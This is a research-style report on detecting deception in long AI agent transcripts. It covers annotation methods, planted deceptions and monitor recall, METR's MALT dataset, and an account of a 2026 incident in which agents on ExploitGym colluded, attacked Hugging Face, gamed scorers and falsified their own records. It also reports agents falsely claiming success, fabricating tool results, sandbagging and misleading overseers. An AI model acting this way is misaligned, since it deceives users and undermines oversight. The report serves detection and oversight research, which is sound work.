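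Many of the deceptive reports claimed a success that hadn't happened. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search quota and deleted no emails, then told the user it had deleted all the eligible ones. Longer runs did not consistently contain more deception, unlike those in the consulting simulation by Xu and colleagues. But the runs averaged only 16 turns, so the results don't show whether the two-stage method works on a transcript of 2,000 turns.

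### Does the structure improve the labels?

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) comes closest to comparing structured and free labelling. Potts and Sudhof had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 label 10,000 ChatGPT conversations for whether the AI had failed and whether the user had shown any sign of noticing. They also sorted the failures that users had not clearly noticed into eight types.

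In one version, the two annotating models labelled the raw conversations. In another, three models first marked each turn for 63 specific signals, such as a user expressing frustration, and the annotating models then received only a short report of those signals. The table gives the annotating models' agreement as kappas.

| What the annotating models saw | Failure or not, and whether visible | Type of failure |
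|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Report of signals only | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Both | 0.77 | 0.68 |

The two models agreed much more often when they worked from the report alone, but this doesn't show that their labels were more accurate. Both received the same report, so if it omitted a failure, both were likely to miss it. They agreed less when they could also see the conversation, perhaps because it contained evidence that the report left out. The annotators were language models rather than people, and 63% of the conversations in the wider study had only one user turn.

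A direct test would give some annotators a belief record and others only the transcript, then compare their speed, recall and false flags. None of the studies described here appears to have done this with human annotators. The reduction from 52.5 hours to half an hour is therefore only a calculation, and it assumes the record contains the right rows.

### When the model overlooked the evidence

A belief record shows what was in the text the model received, but the model can overlook a result in that text. By turn 1,710, the agent in the invented example may have mistakenly believed that an earlier run had succeeded.

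The agent's later behaviour can help show whether it had taken in the result. If it tried to fix the problem at turn 345, or mentioned the failure in its reasoning, it had. If it carried on as though nothing had happened, an annotator should be less certain. The definition of deception used here depends on what the model had reason to believe, so the annotator can still label the claim as misleading, but should not call it a lie without better evidence.

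An investigator with access to the same model could also give it the first 1,709 turns and ask neutrally whether validation had passed. The input would cost about $3.40 at Opus 5.5's prices. If the model answers that validation failed, it could at least retrieve that fact when asked. If it answers that validation passed, the original claim may have been an honest mistake.

However, Smith and colleagues point out that a model that is sustaining a lie may repeat it when questioned. They also warn that a belief a model expresses in one context may not carry over to another. This affects MASK too, where the model states its belief in one prompt and contradicts it in another. When Smith and colleagues asked several Google models about MASK's prompts, most answered that the prompts were unlikely to occur in real use. Some of the contradictions may therefore be role-play.

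### Mistakes in the record

Any mistake in the extraction carries over to the later steps. If the model leaves out turn 340, nothing in the record contradicts the claim at turn 1,710, so no one reads that claim. Checking quotations catches invented text but not missing text.

A missing row can also make an honest agent look deceptive. Suppose the agent reran validation successfully at turn 900 but the extraction missed it. An annotator who read only the linked passages would see a failure followed by a claim of success, and would wrongly confirm the deception flag. Annotators should search the original log for other evidence on the same proposition before confirming any flag.

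The extraction can also mistake the agent's words for real evidence. In one AgentDecept task, GLM 5.3 FlashX wrote text that looked like successful tool results, including return numbers, although the real calls had failed. A model that copied this text into the evidence field would make the agent's report look true. It is safer to have a program fill in that field from the logged tool results, as *LEDGER* does at its lowest level.

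Extraction failures also distort estimates of how common deception is. KnownLieBench's scoring system counted a judge's answer as "no lie" if it was in the wrong format. The average gap between Haiku's and GPT-5.1's deception rates fell from 6.8 to 5.4 percentage points after the researchers removed Haiku's badly formatted answers. A project should report such cases as missing and audit unflagged transcripts as it would for a monitor.

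### Facts the agent never mentioned

A record with rows only for claims can't reveal omissions. MASK has this limit by design, because it covers only explicit false statements.

A belief record can also include a row for each important piece of evidence, whether or not the agent mentioned it. AgentDecept's judge found omissions this way. Omissions account for 69 of the 414 deceptive runs for which its verdicts agreed on the type of deception. In one of these runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 added the songs a user had asked for but gave up on removing others, then reported only the additions.

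The invented transcript could contain hundreds of failed commands that the agent fixed within a few turns, so the extraction needs a rule for which facts to keep. For example, the rule could be to keep any failure still unresolved when the agent reports that it has finished.

### Misleading reports and intent

AgentDecept's labels show that a report was misleading, but not whether the agent meant to mislead. Smith and colleagues distinguish a conditioned response from a statement chosen for its effect on what someone else believes. An agent may end its work by reporting success because such reports were common in its training. Its belief record could look the same as that of an agent that meant to mislead its user.

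Smith and colleagues suggest testing intent by changing the situation slightly and seeing whether the behaviour changes. An investigator could rerun the invented agent from turn 1,709 after telling it that the user can open the validation log. If it usually admits the failure, its original claim probably depended on what it expected the user to find out. If it still claims success, habit or a simple mistake becomes a more likely explanation. One rerun would prove little because an agent's output varies between runs.

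## How can planted deceptions test annotators and judges?

Most of the calculations above need a figure for recall. Measuring recall on ordinary transcripts takes a great deal of reading, because nobody knows how many deceptions they contain. Researchers can instead plant deceptions in transcripts and count how many are found by readers, who can be people, LLM judges or monitors.

### Making a plant

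Suppose that in an honest version of the invented transcript, validation fails at turn 340 and the agent reports the failure to its user at turn 1,710. Researchers can plant a false claim by changing "failed" to "passed" at turn 1,710, and they then know exactly where the claim and the evidence against it are. To plant an omission, they can delete the report instead.

The rest of the transcript has to fit the edited turn. If the agent mentions the failure again at turn 1,900, it has corrected its own false claim. Researchers can rewrite such passages, or restart the agent from the edited turn so that the later text follows from it. The restarted agent may still notice the false claim and correct it, so someone has to read the new ending, which takes more than seven hours for 290 turns.

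Changing the evidence is harder than changing the claim. If researchers edit a successful run at turn 340 to look like a failure, the agent still acts for another 1,370 turns as if the run had succeeded. A careful reader might conclude that the agent overlooked the failure rather than hid it.

Researchers can also elicit deception by instructing an agent to deceive or giving it a reason to. The whole transcript is then consistent, but nobody knows where the deception is, or whether there is any, until someone has read it. Xu and colleagues elicited deception and then used a model to find it, so their labels include that model's mistakes. *DecepEval* (2026) gives each of its 1,532 test cases a neutral version and a version that adds an inducement to deceive. Comparing responses to the two versions shows the effect of the inducement, but each response still needs its own label. The benchmark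 supplies facts about each task to help distinguish deception from inability.

Whichever method researchers use, the transcript must contain enough evidence for a reader to recognise the plant. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a model transcripts without the records of how each run was scored, and asked it to identify reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task). The model missed 65% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs. The paper attributes this to missing evidence. But a model guessing without evidence should be right about half the time, and this one was right only 36% of the time, so something in the transcripts or its instructions probably misled it too.

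### Controls that resemble the plants

If readers saw only plants and untouched transcripts, they could do well by noticing the editing. A test therefore also needs honest transcripts with edits. These are four versions of the same transcript:

| Version | Validation runs | Report at turn 1,710 | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | Fails at turn 340 | "Validation failed" | Honest |
| Plant | Fails at turn 340 | "Validation passed" | Deceptive |
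| Harmless edit | Fails at turn 340 | "The validation run didn't succeed" | Honest |
| Edit that makes the claim true | Fails at turn 340, passes at turn 900 | "Validation passed" | Honest |

Each reader should see only one version, since comparing two would reveal the edit. Flags on the untouched transcripts give the ordinary false positive rate. Flags on the harmless edits show whether readers are reacting to the editing itself. Flags on the last version show whether they distrust any claim of success without checking the evidence.

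Suppose readers flag 85% of the plants, 30% of the harmless edits and 5% of the untouched transcripts. If editing alone draws flags at the same rate in the plants as in the harmless edits, readers may have noticed the deception in only about 79% of the plants. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by counting a plant as caught only when the reader cites both the false claim and the evidence against it.

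A precise estimate of the false positive rate requires many untouched transcripts. If an annotator or judge flags 3 of 60, the estimate is 5%, but the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 14%. Someone should also check the three flagged transcripts, because a transcript that researchers believed honest may contain a real deception.

Matched controls aren't always possible. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines several reward-hacking datasets, but it couldn't pair hacked runs with honest ones in one of them because the runs came from separate task outcomes and not from the same prompt. A reader might then tell the two groups apart by differences in the tasks.

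### Where to put plants, and how many

An overall recall can hide large differences between kinds of deception, so researchers should vary the type of deception, its position in the transcript, and the distance between the false claim and the evidence. Suppose readers catch 51 of 60 plants, as follows:

| Distance between claim and evidence | Plants caught | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
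| Up to 10 turns | 19 of 20 | 95% | 76–99% |
| About 100 turns | 18 of 20 | 90% | 70–97% |
| More than 1,000 turns | 14 of 20 | 70% | 48–85% |
| All | 51 of 60 | 85% | 74–92% |

The overall figure of 85% would be too high for the invented deception, which belongs in the third row. The intervals overlap, so 20 plants at each distance are too few to be sure that distance made a difference. Adding three types of deception and three positions would produce 27 combinations with about two plants each. That would be enough to compare the types overall but not to measure any single combination.

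Researchers also have to decide how rare the plants should be. If half of the transcripts contain one, recall will probably be higher than in a real collection, because people miss more when targets are rare. Putting 60 plants in 2% of the transcripts requires 3,000 transcripts. At the invented length, an LLM judge could read them all for about $12,000, but one person would need 157,500 hours. Researchers can test people at a realistic rate only by mixing the plants into transcripts that those people have to read anyway. Even then, the 60 plants would add 3,150 hours for each person who reads them in full.

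### The seeding estimate

Planted cases can also help estimate how many real ones readers missed:

real cases in total ≈ real cases found × plants inserted / plants found

If the readers who caught 51 of the 60 planted deceptions also found 12 real ones, the estimated total of real deceptions is 12 × 60/51, or about 14, so the readers probably missed about two.

The estimate is imprecise because the numbers are small. Even if recall were exactly 85%, the true total could plausibly be from 12 to 18, and uncertainty about recall widens the range. The method also assumes that real deceptions are as easy to find as planted ones. If the real ones mostly involve distant evidence, for which recall was 70%, the estimate rises to 17.

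The formula comes from software testing, where Harlan Mills proposed inserting known errors into a program and counting how many testers found. Duran and Wiorkowski (1981), in *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content*, showed how to calculate correct confidence limits for the number of errors. In an exercise from Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, testers find 73 of 100 planted errors and 219 real ones. That implies 300 real errors, 81 of them still undiscovered. The 27 planted errors that the testers missed also still have to be removed from the program.

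*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tested the method's assumptions using 17 programs that did the same job and 408 versions of them, each with one planted error. Both the planted and the original errors ranged from easy to very hard to find, which gave some support to the assumption that the two groups are equally difficult overall. But errors of the same type varied in difficulty, so a few planted errors of each type may not represent the rest. In other software tests, errors planted by hand were harder to find than real ones, which would make the seeding estimate of the number of real errors too high.

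The experiment also found that a planted error sometimes corrected a real one. The same could happen in a transcript. For example, an agent may have falsely claimed that validation passed. If researchers believe the transcript is honest and change the failed run to a successful one to plant a deception, they make the claim true and remove a real deception.

### Planted images at airports

Airport security has used planted threats for longer and on a much larger scale. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing a system that showed security staff fictional images of guns and other threats during their shifts and recorded their responses. Airports in many countries now add such images to the X-rays of passengers' bags, typically to 1–4% of them.

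Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, checked whether success with these images predicts success with real objects. They had four years of data from a European airport, covering about 1.2 million planted images and 728 staff, and the results of almost 1,200 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

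Staff who found more planted images also found more real items. A person whose hit rate on planted images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But staff found only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they found of the planted images. Planted images were useful for comparing people or time periods, but they overstated how many real threats staff would find. The same may be true of deceptions planted in transcripts.

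Buser and colleagues found that comparing staff with even modest reliability took about 100 planted images per person, and that justifying decisions about individuals took several hundred. An annotator reading transcripts as long as the invented transcript would need 5,250 hours for 100 plants. A project with long transcripts can therefore realistically measure recall for its annotators as a group, but not rank them individually.

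The airport's system recorded no usable data on false alarms, so staff could have scored well by flagging everything. Airports can measure false alarms by showing staff complete prepared images, some of which contain no threat. Transcript projects can also measure them if they include controls alongside the planted deceptions.

### METR's MALT dataset

The largest collection of this kind for AI agents in this report is MALT, which METR released in October 2025. It has 10,919 transcripts of 21 models attempting 403 software and research tasks. METR built it to test how well monitors detect reward hacking and sandbagging, which is deliberately doing worse than one can. Either may involve deception, but an agent that openly admits to a reward hack is not deceiving anyone.

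| Part of the dataset | Transcripts | Reviewed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Natural runs with a labelled behaviour, including 103 with reward hacking | 171 | all |
| Runs in which METR prompted the behaviour | 1,505 | all |
| Benign runs | 1,014 | all |
| Runs presumed benign | 8,229 | none |

METR found the natural cases by looking for unusual scores, searching for keywords such as "cheating" and "hack", and using models to classify transcripts. People then confirmed each reward hack. These cases may be easier than average for a monitor to detect, because the search was more likely to miss a hack with a normal score and none of the keywords.

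The prompted runs mostly show behaviour resembling sandbagging, such as sabotage and feigned difficulty. METR told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to behave in these ways without getting caught. The model's reasoning often mentioned the instruction, which would have revealed that the run was prompted, so METR used Claude Sonnet 4 to remove those mentions. For example, "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task". METR put all the reasoning in the dataset through the same process, including runs with no such instruction, so that the editing wouldn't reveal which runs were prompted either. It checked about a hundred of the results and found no incorrect edits.

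METR expects about 6% of the labels on the 8,229 unreviewed runs to be wrong. That is about 490 transcripts, almost five times the number of natural reward hacks, so METR used only the reviewed runs to test its monitors.

Its monitors read each transcript in chunks, with the first five messages repeated for context, and scored each chunk from 0 to 10. The best AUROC was 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging, where guessing gives 0.5. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacks and 78% of the sandbagging. Like the windows described earlier, these chunks would probably separate turns 340 and 1,710.

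Hiding the agents' reasoning made monitors worse at detecting sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking, although few reward hacks had visible reasoning to hide. By contrast, *Terminal Wrench* (2026) found that removing all of the agent's commentary cut recall on elicited reward hacks from 82% to 44%.

The monitors also missed some obvious cases. In one, the agent changed the clock so that its program appeared to run 1,000 times as fast. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave this run a score of zero and praised its "valid algorithmic optimizations".

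METR warns that the prompted examples are often obvious and that agents may be capable of subtler behaviour. It doesn't consider good results on MALT sufficient or necessary for detecting real risks. Its attempts to make models reward hack on request mostly failed, and it found no natural examples of the most serious kinds of sandbagging.

The dataset has another weakness as training data for a detector. All 1,505 prompted runs come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but none of the 1,014 reviewed benign runs do. Nearly all the benign runs come from Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. A detector trained on the reviewed runs could therefore do well by recognising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's style. METR's own monitors were not trained on these runs, so this is less likely to have affected its results.

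### Tests from 2026

None of the 2026 datasets described here contains planted deception in transcripts of thousands of turns. The closest in length is HackBench, from *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026). It tests whether models can locate reward hacks in the work of AI research agents, using 128 transcripts with an inserted hack and 41 with a natural one. The median transcript has 264 commands, more than a million characters (about 250,000 tokens) and one labelled hack. Li and colleagues conclude that current research agents can't locate the hacks well enough. These transcripts are about a quarter as long as the invented transcript, and a reward hack may be visible in a single command.

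*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) presents TRACE, a set of 517 synthetic coding transcripts averaging 26 turns. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts, including 249 honest controls designed to take some effort to recognise as honest. Three software engineers reviewed the transcripts, accepted about 81% of those they saw, and rated them 2.96 out of 3 for realism on average. Their agreement on whether a transcript contained a hack had a kappa of 0.78.

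The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it read one transcript at a time and 63% when it compared several. The score is the average of F1, which combines precision and recall, over hacked and honest transcripts, not the share of hacks caught. Guessing would score about 50% on a set as balanced as TRACE, so GPT-5.2 seems to have done no better than chance on single transcripts. Comparison helped, but Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian never gave a judge more than ten transcripts at once, because several models accepted only 200,000 tokens. Two transcripts as long as the invented one wouldn't fit together in the context windows of the current models priced earlier.

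The review may also have made TRACE easier. Engineers rejected more transcripts about subjective hacks, such as needless complexity. A project that drops every plant its reviewers can't recognise removes the cases that readers are most likely to miss.

Judges did much better in two studies of elicited deception, but the records were shorter or the question was simpler. In *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), two researchers labelled 100 single responses to software-development tasks. They agreed on 92% of responses in one type of scenario and 90% in the other. The best judge, Kimi-K2.6, matched their final labels on 94% of responses overall.

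In *When Agents Collude* (2026), agents had a chance to trade on inside information and hide it from their superiors. A person checked 700 runs, found no ambiguous cases, and agreed with the judge on every label assessed. This complete agreement suggests that the cases were very clear.

### Plants that give themselves away

Airport staff sometimes recognise a planted image because it looks artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 planted images. They judged that 24% had visible flaws, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, and that 26% showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. At least one of these problems appeared in 34% of the images.

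The problems were much less common when the system put the weapon in a bag (8%) than in a tray of loose items (65%). A false claim may likewise stand out less in a long progress report than alone in a message. But if researchers plant deceptions only in long reports, readers may learn to neglect short ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend continuing to put some planted images in trays for the same reason.

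In transcripts, an edited sentence might be more formal than the agent's usual style, or a fabricated tool result might have the wrong timestamp. One way to find such traces is to show readers the edited message without the evidence that contradicts it. "Validation passed" at turn 1,710 should then look no more suspicious than the same sentence in an honest transcript. If readers can still pick out the planted messages, they are relying on something other than the deception.

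The synthetic records in Xu's test of data leaks passed a check like this, because monitors that saw only one record did no better than chance. Xu generated the surrounding turns independently of the correct answer, then used a program to look for accidental clues. The program found two filler passages that contained values used in the test.

Annotators can also learn to recognise the planted deceptions. In the airport study by Buser and colleagues, staff found more of the planted images as the years went by, but the data can't show whether they got better at finding threats or just became familiar with the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images every year, and Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the easy ones when the average hit rate approaches 90%. If every planted deception in a set of transcripts is a false claim about validation, annotators will soon check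 those claims first. A project should keep adding new types of deception and hold some back for a final test.

Immediate feedback speeds up this learning. It can be useful in training, but during a test it is better to give feedback after readers have finished. Feedback can also make readers complacent. Buser and colleagues warn that staff who encounter threats only as planted images may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no planted image. An annotator who has found the plant in a long transcript may likewise stop looking for real deceptions.

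The best way to check whether planted deceptions are realistic is to compare recall on them with recall on real cases. Researchers could do this with HackBench, which has both inserted and natural hacks. But it has only 41 natural hacks, so their estimate of recall on those would be accurate only to within about 10 to 15 percentage points.

### Plants in training data

Once a set of planted deceptions is public, developers may include it in the training data of later models. A judge could then reproduce a transcript's label from training without finding the evidence. METR released only the 7,179 transcripts whose tasks were already public and kept the other 3,740 as a private test set.

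A monitor can have a similar advantage if researchers train and test it on planted deceptions from the same source. Zhang and colleagues had too few real examples of concealment and evasive wording to train a detector that reads a model's internal activity, so they wrote 12 scenario templates and had Gemini 3.8 Flash turn them into deceptive and honest dialogues with the relevant passages marked. If dialogues from one template appear in both the training and test data, the detector can do well by recognising the scenario. Researchers should reserve some templates entirely for testing, and preferably include deceptions written by a different model, since a detector can learn one model's way of writing a lie.

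Planted deceptions can also end up in a project's results. Someone who finds an unmarked copy of an edited transcript could report it as a real incident or count it towards the deception rate. Researchers should edit only copies of the original logs and keep a private list of every plant and its location. Annotators shouldn't see that list, but whoever calculates the deception rate needs it to exclude the plants.

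## How did these methods fare in the Hugging Face incident investigation?

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent attacks a piece of software through a specified security flaw. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they tried to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

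Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, tried to establish what the agents had done and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both non-profits. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between late July and mid-August.

### More than three people could read

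The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. At Brysbaert's reading speed, one person would need about 260 hours to read a transcript of five million tokens. Three people working 12 hours a day for six days have a total of 216 hours, which is too little time to read one transcript of that length.

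GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, therefore did most of the reading. The work used roughly $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is about $300 per transcript, although the credits also covered analysis of the messages. At Opus 5.5's prices, one pass over a five-million-token transcript costs $20. The investigators searched the full set of transcripts twelve times, which would cost $240 per transcript at that price, before any follow-up work.

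OpenAI's rate limit on their use of the model also mattered. It was 40 million tokens per minute on the first visit and 400 million on the last. If the transcripts averaged five million tokens, twelve passes over all of them would take about 32 hours at the lower limit and just over three hours at the higher one. A team with only two days on site could revise a prompt and run it again at the higher limit, but hardly at the lower one.

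### How people and models divided the work

Each of the twelve searches, which Wijk and colleagues call classifier sweeps, targeted one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or trying to alert them. Sol read each transcript one context window (the text a model can process at once) at a time. It listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated each from 1 to 5.

Another Sol agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of others, looked up passages in the transcripts and wrote a report. The random selection came from entries that Sol had already listed, so it could reveal false alarms but not anything Sol had missed. People read the reports and checked selected passages against the original transcripts. They also read many of the messages and some randomly chosen parts of transcripts, and questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

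This resembles the staged screening described earlier, but the last stage was overloaded. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and didn't highlight the most important findings. The investigators didn't have time to use much of the output from three of the twelve sweeps. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote on X that they asked the agents to set out their arguments with evidence so people could check them. A person still had to choose which claims to check.

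### Errors in the analysis

Some of the agents' mistakes went unnoticed for a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. A third searched all the transcripts for anything interesting. Closer checking did not support many of its claims, but it did find some real conflicts between agents.

Counting the messages was also difficult. The investigators sorted the entries on the message board and identified about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. They also had Sol pick out important messages from the transcripts, which produced about 110,000 that seemed distinct. Wijk and colleagues think the second count is too high, largely because it included messages that agents had tried but failed to post. A rate per message would have changed by more than a third depending on which total they used.

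Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sorted the messages by purpose using 56 categories. It often confused attempts to trick the scorer directly with attempts to tamper with records, so the investigators merged these two broader groups. Merging made the chart more reliable but removed a distinction that matters for deception. The investigators also had no time to check what surrounding text Terra had received with each message.

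The investigators measured accuracy most carefully for their estimates of when the agents acted. The transcripts didn't record these times, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had seen a clock. To test the estimates, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and predicted each from its neighbours. Half of the predictions were within about 12 seconds of the true time, and 99.8% were within five minutes.

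Even this test was easier than the real task, because known times tend to cluster and so most of the hidden ones had a near neighbour. Errors were much larger where known times were sparse, and the worst was about nine hours. OpenAI also supplied the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates for these were off by at most a few minutes.

Labels for behaviour had no comparable test. The methodology appendix gives no recall or false positive rate for any sweep, and describes no planted deceptions. Wijk and colleagues say that the sweep for agents considering whether to alert humans found ten cases, of which three to six were real. Its precision was therefore 30% to 60%. They conclude that agents very rarely considered alerting anyone, but that conclusion depends on the sweep's recall.

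### Taking the agents' side

In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and described the change as temporary diagnostics. This is deception under the definition used here, because the agent knew what the change did and the description would mislead anyone at Hugging Face who read it. The analysis agent that wrote up the case did not make the deception clear.

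The investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. One of its reasons was that the agent under investigation had approval from "the board", meaning the other agents on the message board. Semafor compared this to excusing a bank robber because his fellow robbers had approved the job. The approval doesn't affect whether the description misled Hugging Face. A rubric like the one in *Confidently Deceptive* might have kept the reviewer focused on that question.

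Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" and said that the agents' code words often confused the AI. The investigators worry that Sol's summaries made the agents' reasoning look better than it was, or made the agents seem more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

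Other passages were harder to judge. One agent reasoned that a method would be "less suspicious". An analysis agent argued that this meant less suspicious to an automatic filter rather than to a person. That may be right, but a reader who tends to excuse agents would also prefer that interpretation.

### Searching for deception

The investigators looked for deception on all three visits. On the first, an analysis agent checked only 10 to 30 transcripts. On the second, they searched all of the roughly 285 transcripts they had at the time for attempts to deceive humans or avoid being detected by them. On the third, they repeated this search on the full set with a slightly different prompt.

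They found that agents often reasoned about getting past automatic checks but rarely about deceiving people. The clearest examples involved people at Hugging Face or other targets of the hacking. Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out much stronger examples, especially if there were only a few. A judge biased toward the agents would also be expected to produce this result, so it is weaker evidence of honesty than one might assume from the number of transcripts.

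Agents had also falsified some of the records the investigators were reading. The first deception search missed this, and the investigators learned of it only on their last visit. They then searched specifically for tampering, and follow-up work identified at least 96 affected transcripts, about 7% of the set. This search still missed several cases, including one involving the agent that had started the message board.

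The first visit may have missed the affected transcripts because the sample was too small. If 7% of transcripts were affected, a random sample of 10 would contain none of them almost half the time, and a sample of 30 about one time in ten. But the second visit's 285 transcripts would have contained about 20 affected ones if they were typical of the full set. The wording of the question was probably a bigger problem on that visit than the sample size, because the question was about deceiving humans and the agents were trying to fool a scorer.

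Robin Sloan makes a related criticism in *digital pantograph*. A model that reads documents to answer a set of questions returns answers to those questions, he argues, while a person who reads them also comes up with new ones. The investigation partly supports him. The tampering search existed only because follow-up work on an earlier search had turned up something unexpected, although models helped with that follow-up.

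The definition also greatly affected the estimated rates. One sweep found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their records. Earlier estimates with looser criteria, which included some other ways of tampering with the scorer, were around 50%.

None of these percentages applies to the whole evaluation. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, but nearly all the transcripts came from agents that had used the message board. If 20,000 agents ran and only the 96 identified cases involved falsified records, the rate over all agents would be about 0.5%, not 7%.

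### Checking what the transcripts covered

OpenAI had selected the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of a break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses or the vulnerabilities the agents used. The investigators couldn't learn how much of the attack was missing from those transcripts by reading them more carefully. They needed a separate record, which the message board provided.

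On their second visit, they drew 100 messages at random, leaving out files, and had an analysis agent search the 285 transcripts for the one in which an agent had written each message. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the search found the source transcripts for only three of them. OpenAI later searched more carefully and found six.

The table gives these results with 95% intervals, along with the later checks. The intervals treat the messages as independent.

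| Check | Messages | Traced to the transcripts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set, investigators' search | 15 about the attack | 3 (20%) | 7–45% |
| First set, OpenAI's search | the same 15 | 6 (40%) | 20–64% |
| First set, OpenAI's replication | about 300 about the attack | 25% | 20–30% |
| Final set, to an agent | 100 of all kinds | 99 (99%) | 95–100% |
| Final set, to a specific action | the same 100 | 93 (93%) | 86–97% |

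With three messages traced, even the upper limit suggests that the first set contained less than half of the attack messages, but with six, it could have contained a majority. The intervals don't account for tracing errors, which were large here because the first search missed at least half of the messages it could have traced.

In its replication, OpenAI started with 2,000 random messages, narrowed them to about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and was able to trace 25% of those. Because the tracing missed some, OpenAI estimated the true share at roughly 30%. The larger sample reduced the interval from more than 35 percentage points to about ten.

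The first 285 transcripts were about 22% of the 1,300 that the investigators eventually had, so a random 285 would have contained about 22% of the attack messages, not much less than the selected set did. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, which was looking for steps in a break-in and had to pick them out from tens of thousands of runs. But it shows that a set of suspicious transcripts can reveal little about the rest of an incident.

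For the final visit, OpenAI searched for ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that contained the message board's address. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. It was also a simple text search, but an agent could hardly use the board without leaving the address in its transcript.

The investigators then drew another 100 messages of all kinds and repeated the check. They found the exact action that produced the message in 93 cases and a likely author in six more. (The categories in their table add up to 101, so they may have counted one message twice.) They conclude that the agents in the final set wrote "well over 95%" of the messages. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, since the lower end of the interval is 94.6%.

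They put the share of activity that the transcripts record lower, at a bit over 90%. Some transcripts end early, and others have gaps where an agent's working environment was reset. In two of the 100 cases, the agent had written the message during a period that a reset later erased. A labeller reading such a transcript could wrongly conclude that the agent had never reported something.

Sampling messages from one board also misses any agents that communicated only elsewhere. The investigators found other channels, including shared files on outside services, but their searches suggested that these carried a small share of the communication.

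The coverage check was probably the most useful sampling in the investigation. It began with 100 messages and led OpenAI to provide about four times as many transcripts. According to Greenblatt, the investigators learned of the falsified records, the main coordinating agent and the overall organisation of the agents' work only after receiving the larger set. They reached a decent understanding of many of these only on the last day.

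### Criticisms and the investigators' reply

OpenAI agreed to seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from its last week. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, before that period began, and they broke into more of OpenAI's systems after it ended. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told The Indian Express that the investigation covered "arguably not even the most important parts". OpenAI published its own report on the whole incident the same day. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI's report left out the prompt it gave the agents and did not reproduce their messages.

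OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. However, OpenAI allowed only 30 of the more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in the private report, so the investigators had to paraphrase some of the others. Outsiders therefore can't relabel most of the evidence. The investigators took no payment, but they acknowledge that their wish for companies to invite outsiders again affected some of their decisions about the text.

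Another objection is that Sol was reviewing an incident it had taken part in. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of Sol, and almost all the rest were copies of an unreleased research model. Sloan points out that a devious model could read related models' messages and report finding nothing. The investigators noticed no lies in Sol's analysis, but aren't confident they would have detected one. Greenblatt says they had no strong reason to expect sabotage. Relabelling a random sample of the transcripts with another developer's model would have shown how much the findings depended on Sol.

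Wijk and colleagues accept that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but they argue that, with this much data, a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. The reading estimate above supports them. However, the time didn't necessarily have to be so short, and each return visit changed their account considerably.

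More time with the transcripts would not have answered every question about intent. The investigators couldn't run the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated, encrypted and closed to its own researchers. So they couldn't test whether its agents would have behaved differently if, for example, they had expected a person to read their records. In July, METR had proposed going further in such investigations by removing parts of a model's training data to see how its behaviour changes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The scope OpenAI agreed to did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

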